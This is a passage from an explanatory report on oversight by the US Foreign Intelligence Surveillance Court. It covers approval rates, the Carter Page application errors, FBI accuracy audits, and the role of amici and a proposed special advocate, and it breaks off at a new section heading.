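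Conor Clarke offered a different defense in the Stanford Law Review Online in 2014, comparing the court with judges who rule on ordinary criminal wiretaps. Those judges also hear only the government and approve almost every application. Prosecutors have good reason not to bring weak applications, since a refusal wastes the work of preparing them. A high approval rate is therefore normal when the government chooses which cases to bring and nobody argues the other side, so the rate alone cannot show that the FISA court is unusually compliant.

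The comparison rebuts the charge that the FISA court is unusual. It doesn't show that the court reviews applications well, because judges in both systems could be approving too much. A defense lawyer may also later challenge a criminal wiretap, which gives prosecutors a reason to screen applications carefully that government lawyers in intelligence cases mostly lack. In the numerical example, two courts could therefore have the same approval rate even if *d* were higher in the FISA court.

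Official figures show that the judges have changed or refused between 23% and 39% of surveillance and search applications in every full year since 2016, which disproves the claim that they sign whatever the government sends. But the figures cannot show whether the judges would notice a false or incomplete account of the facts. A judge can ask, as Boasberg described, whether the evidence in an application is sufficient and still have no way to discover what the FBI left out.

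### The counternarcotics certification

In 2025 the court sent back a proposal that mattered to the government and approved it only after changes. Congress had expanded FISA's definition of "foreign intelligence information" in April 2024 to include information about the international production, distribution or financing of drugs driving overdose deaths. The government then asked the court to approve a new Section 702 certification for this category, along with the rules the agencies would follow.

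The court refused to approve the proposal in February 2025. According to ODNI (2025), it accepted most of the proposal as lawful but objected to how the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA would handle information about Americans. Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a purpose such as countering the drug trade, but information about an American must be necessary to that purpose. The court held that without this stricter test, the two agencies' minimization and querying procedures satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment.

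The government rewrote the procedures and resubmitted the certification, and the court approved it on 9 April. The approval lets only the NSA and the CIA keep, search and share the information for intelligence purposes. The FBI may give them technical help but does not receive the information for its own investigations.

The court rejected the first version of the certification and approved it only after the government changed a rule that applies to every American whose messages the program picks up. A count of final outcomes would show only one certification and one approval. The court did not question the choice of drugs as a subject or whether the collection was wise. ODNI, which is part of the executive branch, describes the grounds of the refusal as "narrow", and that seems fair given how much of the proposal survived.

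The court often changes Section 702 orders. In the Administrative Office's tables for June 2015 to the end of 2024, it never approved a certification without modifying the order. It modified three in 2023 and three in 2024. The numbers for several earlier years were classified when the reports came out. Since a single certification can cover many thousands of targets, a change to one may affect far more people than a change to an order against one engineer. But the tables do not show whether the judges rewrote an important rule or added a reporting duty.

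The public can answer that question for the counternarcotics certification because the government released redacted versions of both opinions in August 2025. In July, it had also published a January 2025 denial under FISA's traditional surveillance provisions. Such documents are rare for individual applications. Boasberg said that when he approved surveillance of a suspected spy, he was "just signing off", without writing an opinion to explain why there was probable cause. For most of the 82 orders that the court modified in 2025, there is probably no published reasoning that shows what the judge changed or why.

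## What happens when the government's application is wrong?

In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side would point out what the government had left out. A one-sided hearing has no opponent to do this, so American rules of legal ethics require a lawyer who appears alone before a judge to disclose every material fact he or she knows, including facts that hurt the client. Lawyers call this the duty of candor.

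The Justice Department lawyer who drafts a FISA application depends on the FBI case agent for the facts, so the lawyer can honestly report everything they know and still mislead the judge. Horowitz (2019), in *Examining the Inspector General's Report on Alleged Abuses*, told senators that the FBI's accuracy rule for agents was among the most important safeguards in the process. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's Inspector General (its internal watchdog), had just finished examining a case in which that safeguard failed.

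### Four applications to watch Carter Page

Carter Page advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. On 31 July 2016 the FBI opened Crossfire Hurricane, an investigation into whether people linked to the campaign were coordinating with Russia, and in August it opened a case on Page. Horowitz's staff at the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses for their *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019).

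The agents first proposed FISA surveillance of Page in August 2016. Government lawyers decided they needed more evidence that he was a Russian agent, though FBI attorneys considered it a "close call", according to Horowitz. On 19 September the agents received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm was paying to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Steele reported that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow and acted as a go-between in a conspiracy between the campaign and the Kremlin. The agents went back to the lawyers the same day, and a FISA court judge signed the first order on 21 October.

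The government renewed the order in January, April and June 2017. A different judge approved each application, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months. No amicus took part, because Congress had not designed the 2015 panel for routine, fact-based applications. All four applications relied entirely on Steele's reports for the allegation that Page had coordinated with Russia over the election. The FBI never had independent evidence for Steele's specific claims about Page.

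More senior officials than usual read the first application. One of them, Stuart Evans, worried that Steele might be working for someone connected to Hillary Clinton's campaign or the Democratic Party, and he kept asking about it. Because of his questions, the application gave the judges some warning about Steele's reports, in a footnote saying that the FBI "speculates" that Steele's employer was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign.

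### What the judges did not know

The Justice Department's inspector general found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application. The government repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more.

The most troubling omission concerned Page's relationship with another American agency, since identified as the CIA, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees judged that he had been candid. The FBI's application cited his contacts with one of those officers as evidence against him, without mentioning that he had reported them.

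The Justice Department lawyer drafting the application had asked the FBI case agent about this. The agent replied that any relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", although the other agency had given the FBI the correct dates about a month earlier. A judge who asked the same question would presumably have received the same wrong answer.

The first application also left out or misstated other facts that might have weakened the case:

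- Page had told an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager for whom he was supposedly acting as go-between.
- Page had denied meeting the two Russians in Moscow.
- George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, had denied to an informant that the campaign was working with Russia on the release of stolen emails.
- Steele himself had described one of his key sources as a "boaster" who might embellish.
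- The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to his FBI handler, most of it had not been corroborated and prosecutors had never used it in a criminal case.

Page and Papadopoulos could have been lying, and a judge might have discounted their denials. But the agents left the denials out, and so made that judgment themselves.

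The errors grew more serious with the renewals. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed the person who had gathered most of Steele's information, and that person's account contradicted several of Steele's central claims. The agents did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers about the contradictions. In the second and third renewal applications, the government told the judges only that the FBI had met this source and found the source "truthful and cooperative". The judges would naturally have taken this as support for Steele. In a July 2018 letter to the court, the department still cited the interview as corroboration of his reports.

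In June 2017, before the last renewal, the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the application wanted a definite answer about whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, asked the agency's liaison, who replied by email that Page had, or had once had, a relationship with it. Clinesmith inserted the words "not a source" into the email and sent it to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed. Horowitz's investigators discovered the change and reported it to the Attorney General and the FBI director. In August 2020, Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and he later received probation.

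The investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the order, or that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone. But they were not satisfied with the agents' explanations that they had forgotten or had not thought the missing facts important. Horowitz declined to guess whether the judges would have refused the applications if they had known everything, but he concluded that the errors made the evidence look stronger than it was.

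Neither the four judges nor the officials who reviewed the applications found these errors. Chin argues in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that the errors would probably never have been discovered without the political fight over the Russia investigation. He also quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who thinks the government is probably watching ordinary people based on similarly flawed applications that no inspector general will ever examine.

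### The court's orders of 2019 and 2020

The court responded publicly, which it rarely does. On 17 December 2019, eight days after the Inspector General's findings appeared, presiding judge Rosemary Collyer wrote that the FBI's handling of the applications was the opposite of what the duty of candor required. She gave the government until 10 January to explain how it would make future applications accurate.

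Her successor, James Boasberg, dealt with the Page surveillance itself in an order of 7 January 2020. By then the Justice Department had conceded that "there was insufficient predication to establish probable cause" for at least two of the renewals (order quoted in Chin). Those two renewals, of April and June 2017, covered roughly the second half of the surveillance. The department took no position on the first two orders but agreed to lock away the information collected under all four. In March 2020 Boasberg also barred FBI and Justice Department staff under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from preparing applications for the court.

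By the government's account, the court had approved months of surveillance of an American without a sufficient legal basis. The court learned this more than two years after the surveillance ended.

### Twenty-nine more applications

Horowitz next wanted to know whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI already had a system, the "Woods Procedures", that should have prevented some of the errors. Since 2001, the case agent has had to compile a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. A supervisor must check this Woods file and sign a form before the application goes to the court.

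In early 2020, Horowitz's auditors visited eight FBI field offices and examined 29 of the 3,399 applications the FBI had made over five years to surveil or search Americans. They chose the 29 by judgment, not at random, so the results can't be generalized to the rest.

In March 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on an audit of 29 FISA applications. The FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of them, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found statements that appeared to be wrong or poorly supported in each of the other 25, with an average of about 20 such problems per application and about 65 in the worst one. The FBI accepted the findings and said that reforms its director had ordered in December 2019 would fix the problems, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA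 Applications*.

On 3 April the FISA court ordered the Justice Department to say how many of the errors were material and whether any had made the court's orders invalid. FBI lawyers then checked the 29 applications against the bureau's wider records as well as the Woods files. The department eventually reported 209 errors in 27 of the applications. It considered four material and said none had undermined a finding of probable cause.

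DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (September 2021), which gave the final results, counted a further 209 cases in which the Woods file lacked adequate support for a statement but the FBI later found support elsewhere. (The two totals match by coincidence.) An FBI inventory also showed that Woods files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020.

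The department sorted the 205 errors it considered immaterial into five groups:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement differs from the source document | 93 | The application said the target had returned from a country of concern; the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | A records review took place in July 2015, not November |
| Typographical error | 38 | "Will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready" |
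| No support found anywhere | 17 | The application attributed information to a relative of the target; the document did not mention a relative |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The application cited a public social media search; an informant had supplied the information |

In one of the four material errors, the government told the court that a target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that he did so to provoke the police. In another, it described a target as supporting a particular group when the evidence showed support for a cause. In the third, it could not show how recently the target had used a bank account. In the fourth, it did not tell the court how reliable an informant was.

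### Why the department and the Inspector General disagreed

The Justice Department thought these results were fairly reassuring. It had flagged 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it reviewed, or about one in 41, and judged only one of those 64 material. Lawfare, a national security law site, also described the mistakes as mostly technical and noted that none had affected a ruling. The department's method resembles the one American courts use when a defendant challenges a search warrant, in which the judge sets aside the false statements and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause.

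The Inspector General was asking whether the FBI's checks worked, and the auditors deliberately made no judgment about which errors were material. If agents and supervisors had followed the procedures, they would have caught many of these errors before the court saw them. A wrong date may do no harm, but the same careless check could miss a serious mistake in the next application.

DOJ OIG also objected to how the government described the results. In July 2020 the FBI told the press that the 201 immaterial errors reported by then included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. It did not mention that 124 of them were other kinds of errors. DOJ OIG said that such statements showed a failure to recognize the risks, and that some FBI field staff had also played down the problem.

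Both readings are defensible, but the department's depends heavily on its own judgment of what is material. In a criminal case, a defense lawyer could argue that naming the wrong continent for a trip mattered in a counterintelligence investigation. Here the department decided whether the error was material, and the target never knew the question had come up. Internal reviewers had been just as lenient before the audit. In 34 accuracy reviews, they identified about 390 problems and considered none material.

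### What a file check cannot find

Suppose the FBI writes that the AI engineer in Seattle met a foreign intelligence officer on 4 March. The Woods file contains a surveillance log that records the meeting, so the statement passes the check. But the FBI's other records include a note from the engineer's employer saying that he reported the meeting to company security the next morning. Nobody checking the application against the Woods file would see the note, because no sentence in the application refers to it.

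To find an omission like this, someone has to read the whole case file and ask what the judge should have been told, which takes far longer than a file check. The auditors did not attempt this for the 29 applications, so we can learn little from their figures about how often the FBI leaves out important facts. A file check can still catch an omission if the missing context happens to be in the file, as it was for the man who had been provoking the police.

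The procedures had two further gaps that mattered in the Page case. When a statement came from an informant, the agent had to verify only that the informant had said it, not that it was true, so an agent could follow the rules and still give the court a false story from Steele. The agent also had to check whether the target had ever been an FBI source, but that check would not reveal Page's relationship with another agency.

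Still, a proper file check would have prevented some of the Page errors. The FBI told the court that Steele had not given his information directly to Yahoo News, reasoning that he had shared it only with the FBI and his client. But the Woods file contained a document showing that he had also given it to the State Department.

In May 2020 the Justice Department began reviewing some applications for completeness as well as accuracy. Its officials told the auditors that these reviews took a lot of time but had already been useful.

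### Earlier misstatements in 2000, 2009 and 2011

The FBI adopted the Woods Procedures because of errors that the Justice Department reported to the FISA court in September 2000. The errors were in some 75 applications related to terrorism investigations. Some applications misstated whether the target was also under criminal investigation, and one failed to disclose the target's past relationship with the FBI. The court stopped accepting sworn statements from one FBI agent. The Inspector General found similar failures in the Page case nearly twenty years later.

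The next two cases involved whole programs. From 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect American telephone records in bulk, provided it searched them only with numbers it reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the department disclosed that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that test. The government had described the list incorrectly to the court for more than two years. Judge Walton wrote that the court could no longer rely on the government's assurances. From March 2009 he required the NSA to get the court's approval before searching for a number, unless someone's life was in immediate danger. The court lifted this restriction later that year, after the government reviewed the program.

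In 2011 the government told the court that part of its Section 702 collection, which took data directly from the internet's main cables, was picking up bundles of messages. Some bundles included emails between people inside the United States who had nothing to do with the target. Judge John Bates had not known this when he approved the collection. In an opinion of 3 October, he wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. He ruled that the procedures for this part of the collection violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government changed the procedures, and he approved the new version in November.

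In all three cases, the government reported its own mistakes. This is evidence that the duty of candor works to some extent, since officials told the court things that damaged the government and that the court would have struggled to discover. But the reports came after months or years of surveillance based on wrong information. Neither the press nor the judges found these errors. In the Page case and the 29 audited applications, finding them took an inspector general with access to the FBI's files.

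### What the court can do afterwards

The court's rules require the government to tell the judge immediately when it discovers that it has misstated or omitted a material fact. The judge can then demand an explanation, order the government to lock away or destroy information, narrow a program or refuse to hear from particular officials. The court has used all of these powers, though it has mostly left destruction to the agencies' own procedures. It has no investigators of its own, so it usually has to ask the Justice Department to find out what went wrong at the department itself or at the FBI.

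Restricting a whole program can be a strong remedy, as the 2009 order was, because the government wants to keep using the program. Remedies are weaker when the surveillance is over. Locking away the Page material prevented officials from using it further, but they had already been able to read his communications for 11 months.

Most of the newer rules are meant to prevent errors. After the Page findings, the FBI director ordered more than 40 corrective steps, including new forms for agents to report evidence against their own theory. The Justice Department promised to increase oversight positions by 50 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications*. The department also planned to stop warning FBI offices in advance which applications it would review. Since July 2021, the case agent has usually sworn to the facts,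 instead of a headquarters official who knew the case only from the field office's reports.

Congress responded to the Page case when it renewed Section 702 in April 2024. The rules on labeling political material and sending renewals back to the first judge were part of that law. *Review and Reform* (Klein, 2026) also lists requirements that every factual claim appear in a sworn statement and that a designated lawyer scrutinize every application to monitor an American. The law also raised the penalties for misconduct by people who prepare applications. Klein, who supports Section 702, told the Senate that Congress should let these changes take effect before making other deep changes to the law.

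Several of these measures would probably have helped in the Page case. A single judge hearing all four applications could have compared the government's answers, and might have asked why months of surveillance had not confirmed Steele's account. The government would also have had to describe Steele's work more plainly. But agents would still choose which facts to pass on, and those in the Page case said they had not recognized that the missing facts mattered. The threat of punishment does little to prevent an agent from leaving out a fact without recognizing its importance.

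A new rule also doesn't guarantee that the FBI will follow it. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the bureau to get a warrant before reading Americans' Section 702 data in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026) writes in *Review and Reform* that it never did. The Inspector General reported in October 2025 that improper searches of this data had fallen substantially since the 2024 law, as Klein points out. Goitein replies that the FBI did not track searches made by one method, so nobody knows how many of those broke the rules. The court's unpublished March 2026 ruling reportedly concerns similar searches.

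### Recent findings in ordinary courts

Federal judges normally presume that officials act properly and that government lawyers tell them the truth. Several judges questioned that presumption in 2025 and 2026. Their cases don't show that the government misled the FISA court in those years, but they involve many of the same institutions, and the judges learned things that a judge hearing only one side would probably have missed.

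In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her devices. Magistrate judge William Porter had approved the warrant after hearing only from the government. The application did not mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which limits searches for journalists' work. Natanson and the Post went to court, and in February Porter wrote that the omission had seriously damaged his confidence in the government's disclosures. The Justice Department wanted a separate team of its own staff to search the devices, but Porter decided the court would do it.

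Grand juries, which decide whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime, also hear only the prosecution. In September 2025 one indicted James Comey, the former FBI director who had certified the first Page application, on charges of lying to Congress. That November, magistrate judge William Fitzpatrick found that the prosecutor appeared to have misstated the law to the grand jury twice, and he ordered the government to give the defense the grand jury materials. The government objected that he had misread the record, and a district judge put his order on hold. Another judge then dismissed the case because the prosecutor's appointment had been unlawful, so nobody settled whether she had misstated the law.

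Judge Sara Ellis had more evidence to work with in Chicago, where journalists and protesters sued over immigration agents' use of force. In November 2025 she found much of the government's evidence unreliable after comparing it with video. She wrote that Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander, had admitted lying about the events that led him to throw tear gas at a crowd. The government defended its agents and appealed. An appeals court suspended her order against the agents because it was too broad, but did not decide whether her factual findings were right.

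In each of these cases the people affected knew what the government had done and had lawyers who could challenge its account, which is almost never true of a FISA target. If the government secretly disabled an AI company's data center, the company would know at once that its machines had stopped, but it might not know that the government was responsible or what officials had told a judge.

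## What did the 2015 amicus reform change?

The 2015 reform gave the FISA court a standing panel of security-cleared outsiders, known as amici, whom its judges can call on to argue against the government or explain a technology. The judges appoint only a few a year, mostly to argue about what the law means. They would almost certainly not appoint one for an ordinary application to monitor the engineer in Seattle.

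### The advocate Congress rejected

FISA judges could already invite outside help before 2015, but they seldom did. Chin describes the Court of Review's first hearing, in 2002, where twelve senior government lawyers met in a secure room and nobody appeared for the other side. The court had accepted written briefs from two outside groups but did not let their lawyers speak. One judge said that a reader of the transcript might think the FISA court itself was the government's adversary.

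Congress took up the problem after June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed two mass surveillance programs that the court had approved. That August, Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a permanent office under a "special advocate", who could ask to take part in cases and appeal rulings. The first version of the USA FREEDOM Act, introduced in October, proposed a similar office. In January 2014, President Obama asked instead for a panel of outside advocates for significant cases.

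The judiciary objected to a permanent advocate. Judge John Bates, who had written the 2011 opinion on the NSA's internet collection, sent Congress the judges' comments in January 2014. He argued that most FISA applications depend on facts about one target, and that an advocate who could neither speak to the target nor investigate independently would add little. He also warned that an opponent might make the government less willing to volunteer sensitive or unfavorable information, and that full-time participation would take up the court's time and staff. If Congress wanted the court to hear outside views, Bates preferred to let the judges decide when.

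Congress largely followed that advice. Section 401 of the USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June 2015, created the panel and left the judges in control of it.

### What the law lets an amicus do

Under U.S. Congress' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), as amended, the presiding judges of the FISA court and the Court of Review jointly name at least five people to serve as amici. They need expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field, and must be eligible for a security clearance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people. Six are lawyers, including Laura Donohue, the Georgetown professor whose history of the court counted its early orders. The other four work in computer security or technology.

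The court must appoint a panel member when, in its own opinion, an application "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it issues a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". The law does not say what would make an appointment inappropriate. The court may also appoint anyone it chooses in any other case, for example to explain a technology.

Suppose the FBI wanted to reach the engineer's messages through a new method that also touched other customers' accounts. The court's rules would require the government to explain the method in writing. If the judge thought the method raised a new legal question, the judge would have to appoint an amicus or make a finding against appointing one. If the judge thought the question was settled, the judge would hear only from the government, and no outsider would know that the judge had made that decision.

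An amicus can read the application, relevant precedents and any other material that the court considers relevant. However, the amicus may see classified material only as far as national security allows, and the government does not have to hand over privileged information. The court can still talk to the government without the amicus present. An amicus can ask the court to appoint another amicus to help, but can consult other panel members about the case only if the court agrees that this is relevant.

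The amicus has no right to appeal. After ruling, the FISA court must send a legal question to the Court of Review if it decides that review is needed to keep rulings uniform or would serve the interests of justice. So when a judge approves a government request over the amicus's objection, the Court of Review normally hears the case only if the FISA court decides it should. The government can appeal a refusal without permission.

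### How often the courts appoint one

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many appointments the courts made, whom they appointed, and how many times they found an appointment inappropriate. In the last seven months of 2015, the two courts made four appointments, though the panel did not exist for most of that period. They also found five times that a mandatory appointment was not appropriate, but in three of those matters they appointed someone under their discretionary power instead.

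In 2024 the courts made seven amicus appointments, involving five people: Amy Jeffress, Kirby Mayo, David Kris, Marc Zwillinger and Steven Lane. The FISA court received 352 applications that year. Seven is 2% of 352, but the share of applications with an amicus was probably lower. The Administrative Office counts two appointments when a court appoints two people in the same matter, or when both courts appoint the same person in one case. Some of the seven appointments concerned Section 702 certifications, which are not among the 352 applications.

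No judge in 2024 found that appointing an amicus would be inappropriate. Since the law requires either an appointment or such a finding when an application raises a novel or significant question, the judges must have thought that only a handful of the year's applications raised one. They may have been right, since most applications are for familiar kinds of surveillance and differ mainly in their facts. But outsiders can't check whether a judge overlooked a new question in an application where no amicus was appointed.

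The counts also exclude the seven proposals that the government dropped or narrowed between 2017 and 2020 because the court was considering appointing an amicus. The reform restrained the government in those cases even though no amicus appeared.

### Cases the amici lost

Amici have argued about a wide range of subjects. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists the government's power to keep telephone records after the 2015 law took effect, its partly automated vetting of immigrants it did not suspect of anything, and a "highly sensitive technique" for Section 702 collection.

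An early test concerned FBI searches of Section 702 data. Agents could search messages the government had collected from foreign targets for information about Americans, including in ordinary criminal investigations. In 2015 Jeffress argued that searches unrelated to foreign intelligence violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the FBI's rules that November. But he ordered the government to report each time agents looked at an American's information after a search meant to find evidence of an ordinary crime, so the court would learn how often this happened.

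The amici also lost a dispute over the meaning of "facilities" in FISA, which requires the government to show probable cause for each facility or place it wants to monitor. The FBI raised the question in a draft application in December 2018, and the court appointed Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they argued for a narrow definition, which the government has redacted from the published opinion.

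Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected their definition in March 2020 and gave "facilities" its ordinary, broad meaning. She reasoned that Congress had paired the word with "places", and that a narrow reading could prevent the court from ordering some companies to help with surveillance. The application covered three phone numbers, and she held that a judge must find probable cause for each number separately.

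### Cases the government lost

The amici had more success in 2018. That January, Congress required agencies to record every search term they used to look for an American's information in Section 702 data. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. In October, Judge James Boasberg held that this did not satisfy the statute. He also found that the FBI's rules on searches fell short of the Fourth Amendment, partly because agents had run large numbers of improper searches. He did not adopt all of the amici's arguments, but he favored a remedy they had proposed, which would require agents to write down their reason for a search before reading the results.

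The government appealed, and amici took part before the Court of Review as well. In July 2019 that court upheld the ruling on record-keeping but did not decide the constitutional question. The FBI changed its procedures, and Boasberg approved the new version in September. This was a rare case in which judges on both courts heard from someone other than the government about a rule that affected many Americans.

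In January 2025 the court denied outright an FBI application to use a classified technique under FISA's traditional surveillance provisions. The judge had appointed an amicus because the application raised novel or significant legal questions. ODNI (2025) reports that the court denied it because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each of the facilities involved. Collyer had interpreted the same requirement in 2020, when the government won.

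ODNI's announcement of the ruling does not include the amicus's arguments. The judge may have accepted those arguments, reached the same result for other reasons, or seen the problem before appointing the amicus.

That uncertainty applies to the other cases too. Judges appoint amici when a request is legally difficult, and the government is most likely to lose those requests anyway. FISA judges had also ruled against the government before the panel existed, as Bates did in 2011 when he struck down part of the Section 702 procedures. In 2018, the FBI's proposal conflicted with a law only nine months old, which the court may have noticed without an amicus. The record of wins and losses therefore can't show how much the amici contributed.

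Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. He concluded that amici had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties, and that they had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence. These interviews are the best available accounts of the court's closed proceedings, but they come from a small group describing its own work, and the study ends in 2021. Chin also warns that the opinions the government chooses to release may not be representative.

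### When the law is clear and the facts are wrong

In the worst known failures, the government usually gave the court the wrong facts. The FBI left evidence out of the Carter Page applications, and the NSA misdescribed its collection in 2009 and 2011. An amicus can argue that the government has misread the statute, but has little way of discovering that an agent left an interview out of an application.

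In the engineer's case, an amicus might persuade the judge to forbid the FBI's new method but never learn that the engineer had reported his meeting with the foreign intelligence officer. The employer's note about the report is in the FBI's files, not in the application. The amicus could ask for more documents, but would need some reason to suspect that they existed.

A technical amicus could narrow this gap in cases about how a system works. The 2009 and 2011 misstatements both concerned the design of NSA programs, and a specialist might have asked how the NSA chose the numbers on its list or whether its equipment could pick out single emails. A technical expert would have helped much less in the Page case, where the missing facts were about people and what they had said.

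### Giving the amicus more power

After the Page findings, Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have made it normal practice to appoint an amicus in more kinds of case, including sensitive investigations involving political candidates, religious groups or the press. It would also have given amici wider access to the evidence and a way to seek review of a ruling. The Senate adopted the amendment by 77 votes to 19 in May 2020, but the Justice Department opposed the bill, President Trump threatened to veto it, and it never became law.

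The amendment would probably have covered the first application to monitor Page, who had advised a presidential campaign. An amicus might have pressed the government on who was paying Christopher Steele, a question that one Justice Department official had to ask several times. An amicus with access to the underlying evidence might also have found Page's recorded denials. But if the amicus had asked about Page's work for the CIA, the FBI agent could have given the same wrong answer he gave the department's lawyer.

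In April 2024, Congress began requiring the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviews Section 702 certifications or procedures, unless the court finds that doing so is inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The court must try to choose someone who knows both privacy and intelligence collection. Once it has appointed an amicus, it must rule within 60 days of the government's submission, unless a judge finds that extraordinary circumstances require more time and that the extension is consistent with national security.

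The same law limits an amicus, in every type of case, to addressing "the specific issues identified by the court". This keeps cases short and stops an amicus from turning every review into an argument over the whole program. It also means that an amicus who notices a problem the judge has missed has no right to raise it.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected to this limit while the bill was before the House. It also argued that requiring experience of intelligence collection would fill these cases with former intelligence officials. Goitein (2026) made both criticisms in testimony to Congress and urged it to strengthen the amici's role. The limit on issues seems more serious, since former officials sometimes argue against their old agencies. Kris and Johnson, who had both worked for the government, argued against the FBI's position in the "facilities" case.

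The court framed the questions for amici in two later cases. In July 2024, it asked them whether a new ban on most FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime applied to information collected under older certifications. According to ODNI, the court also asked about the NSA's rules for searches used to vet travelers. In January 2025, during its yearly Section 702 review, the court asked amici how legal interpretations from the counternarcotics certification would affect the procedures before it.

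The second review also covered how well the FBI had followed the search rules, and the judge thought its compliance was improving. ODNI (2025) does not list compliance among the questions the court gave the amici. If ODNI's summary is complete, the amici debated what the statute meant, while the judge relied on the government's own reports to assess the FBI's conduct.

The reported March 2026 ruling on the FBI's filters came out of the next yearly review, so the court should have appointed an amicus unless it found a reason not to. EPIC has sued to obtain the opinion, which might show whether an amicus helped find the problem.

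### A lawyer for every application against an American

The 2024 law also addressed ordinary applications. It requires the presiding judge to designate at least one lawyer to review every application for electronic surveillance of an American. The lawyer analyzes in writing whether the evidence supports probable cause and what weaknesses the application has, and recommends whether the judge should approve, refuse or change it, or demand more information.

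This comes closer to addressing the problem in the Page case than the amicus rules do, because the lawyer must examine the evidence and reviews routine cases. But the court's staff were already writing similar analyses in 2013, when Judge Walton described them. The new provision makes the work compulsory and guarantees the judge a recommendation. It does not make the lawyer an advocate for the target or require anyone to read the FBI's case file. In the engineer's case, the lawyer might notice that the application relies heavily on one unexplained payment, but would have no better chance than the judge of finding the employer's note.

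### A permanent advocate who audits

Chin argues that no adjustment to the amicus panel will be enough and proposes a permanent office of the FISA special advocate. He revives the idea Congress rejected in 2015 and adds a new duty, checking applications after the court has approved them.

The staff of a permanent office would remember what the government had told the court in earlier cases, whereas an amicus is appointed for one matter. The audits matter more, because they could uncover facts that an application left out. If the office chose the engineer's application for review and had access to the case file, it could compare the two and find the employer's note. It could then tell the judge, who could stop the surveillance or demand an explanation. Agents drafting an application would also know that someone outside the executive branch might later read whatever they left out.

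Audits partly answer Bates's first objection. He was right that an advocate who could see only the application would have little to say about most targets, which is a good reason to give the advocate the file. But an auditor would still depend on what the FBI had written down, and could not interview the engineer without revealing the surveillance.

The objection about delay is weaker for audits than for hearings, because an audit happens after approval and need not hold up surveillance. Hearings with an amicus can take time. Almost 15 months passed between the FBI's draft in the "facilities" case and Collyer's ruling, though it is not clear how much of that was due to the amici. In the 2025 review, the government submitted its Section 702 certifications on 17 January, and the court appointed Jeffress and Mayo four days later (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2025). The court ruled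 on 18 March, the last day of the 60-day limit. Approvals from the year before were still in force, so the wait did not have to interrupt collection.

Chin found that amici have not substantially delayed intelligence gathering, which is reassuring, but the finding covers only the few cases in which they took part. If an advocate could contest every application, of which there were 352 in 2024, the court would need more of its judges' time or a rule limiting the advocate to important applications.

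It is harder to judge whether an advocate would make the government less candid. The government itself reported the 2009 and 2011 problems to the court, and officials might volunteer less if an opponent would use their admissions against them. But the FBI withheld important facts about Page when it faced no opponent. In ordinary criminal cases, prosecutors must give the defense important evidence that helps the accused, and courts do not deny the accused a lawyer because prosecutors are reluctant to share it. An advocate who could inspect files would also depend less on what officials volunteered.

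Checking every application would not be an unusual burden either. The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search of Section 702 data for an American's information within 180 days of the search. The requirement applied for up to two years. ODNI counted 7,413 such search terms used by the FBI in 2025. Auditing a full case file takes far longer than checking one search, but an advocate would have only a few hundred applications to choose from and could examine a random sample. Unlike the department's auditors, Chin's advocate would not work for the Attorney General, who approves the applications.

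## What does telling legislators achieve, compared with asking a court?

Legislators who learn of a secret operation can make it politically risky for the president and, over months, help cut off its funding, but they cannot forbid it. A FISA court judge can refuse a surveillance request, but only if the government submits one. The warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush began in October 2001 tested both checks. His administration told a few legislators and two successive presiding judges of the FISA court about the program, but for years it asked none of them for permission.

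### What briefed legislators can do

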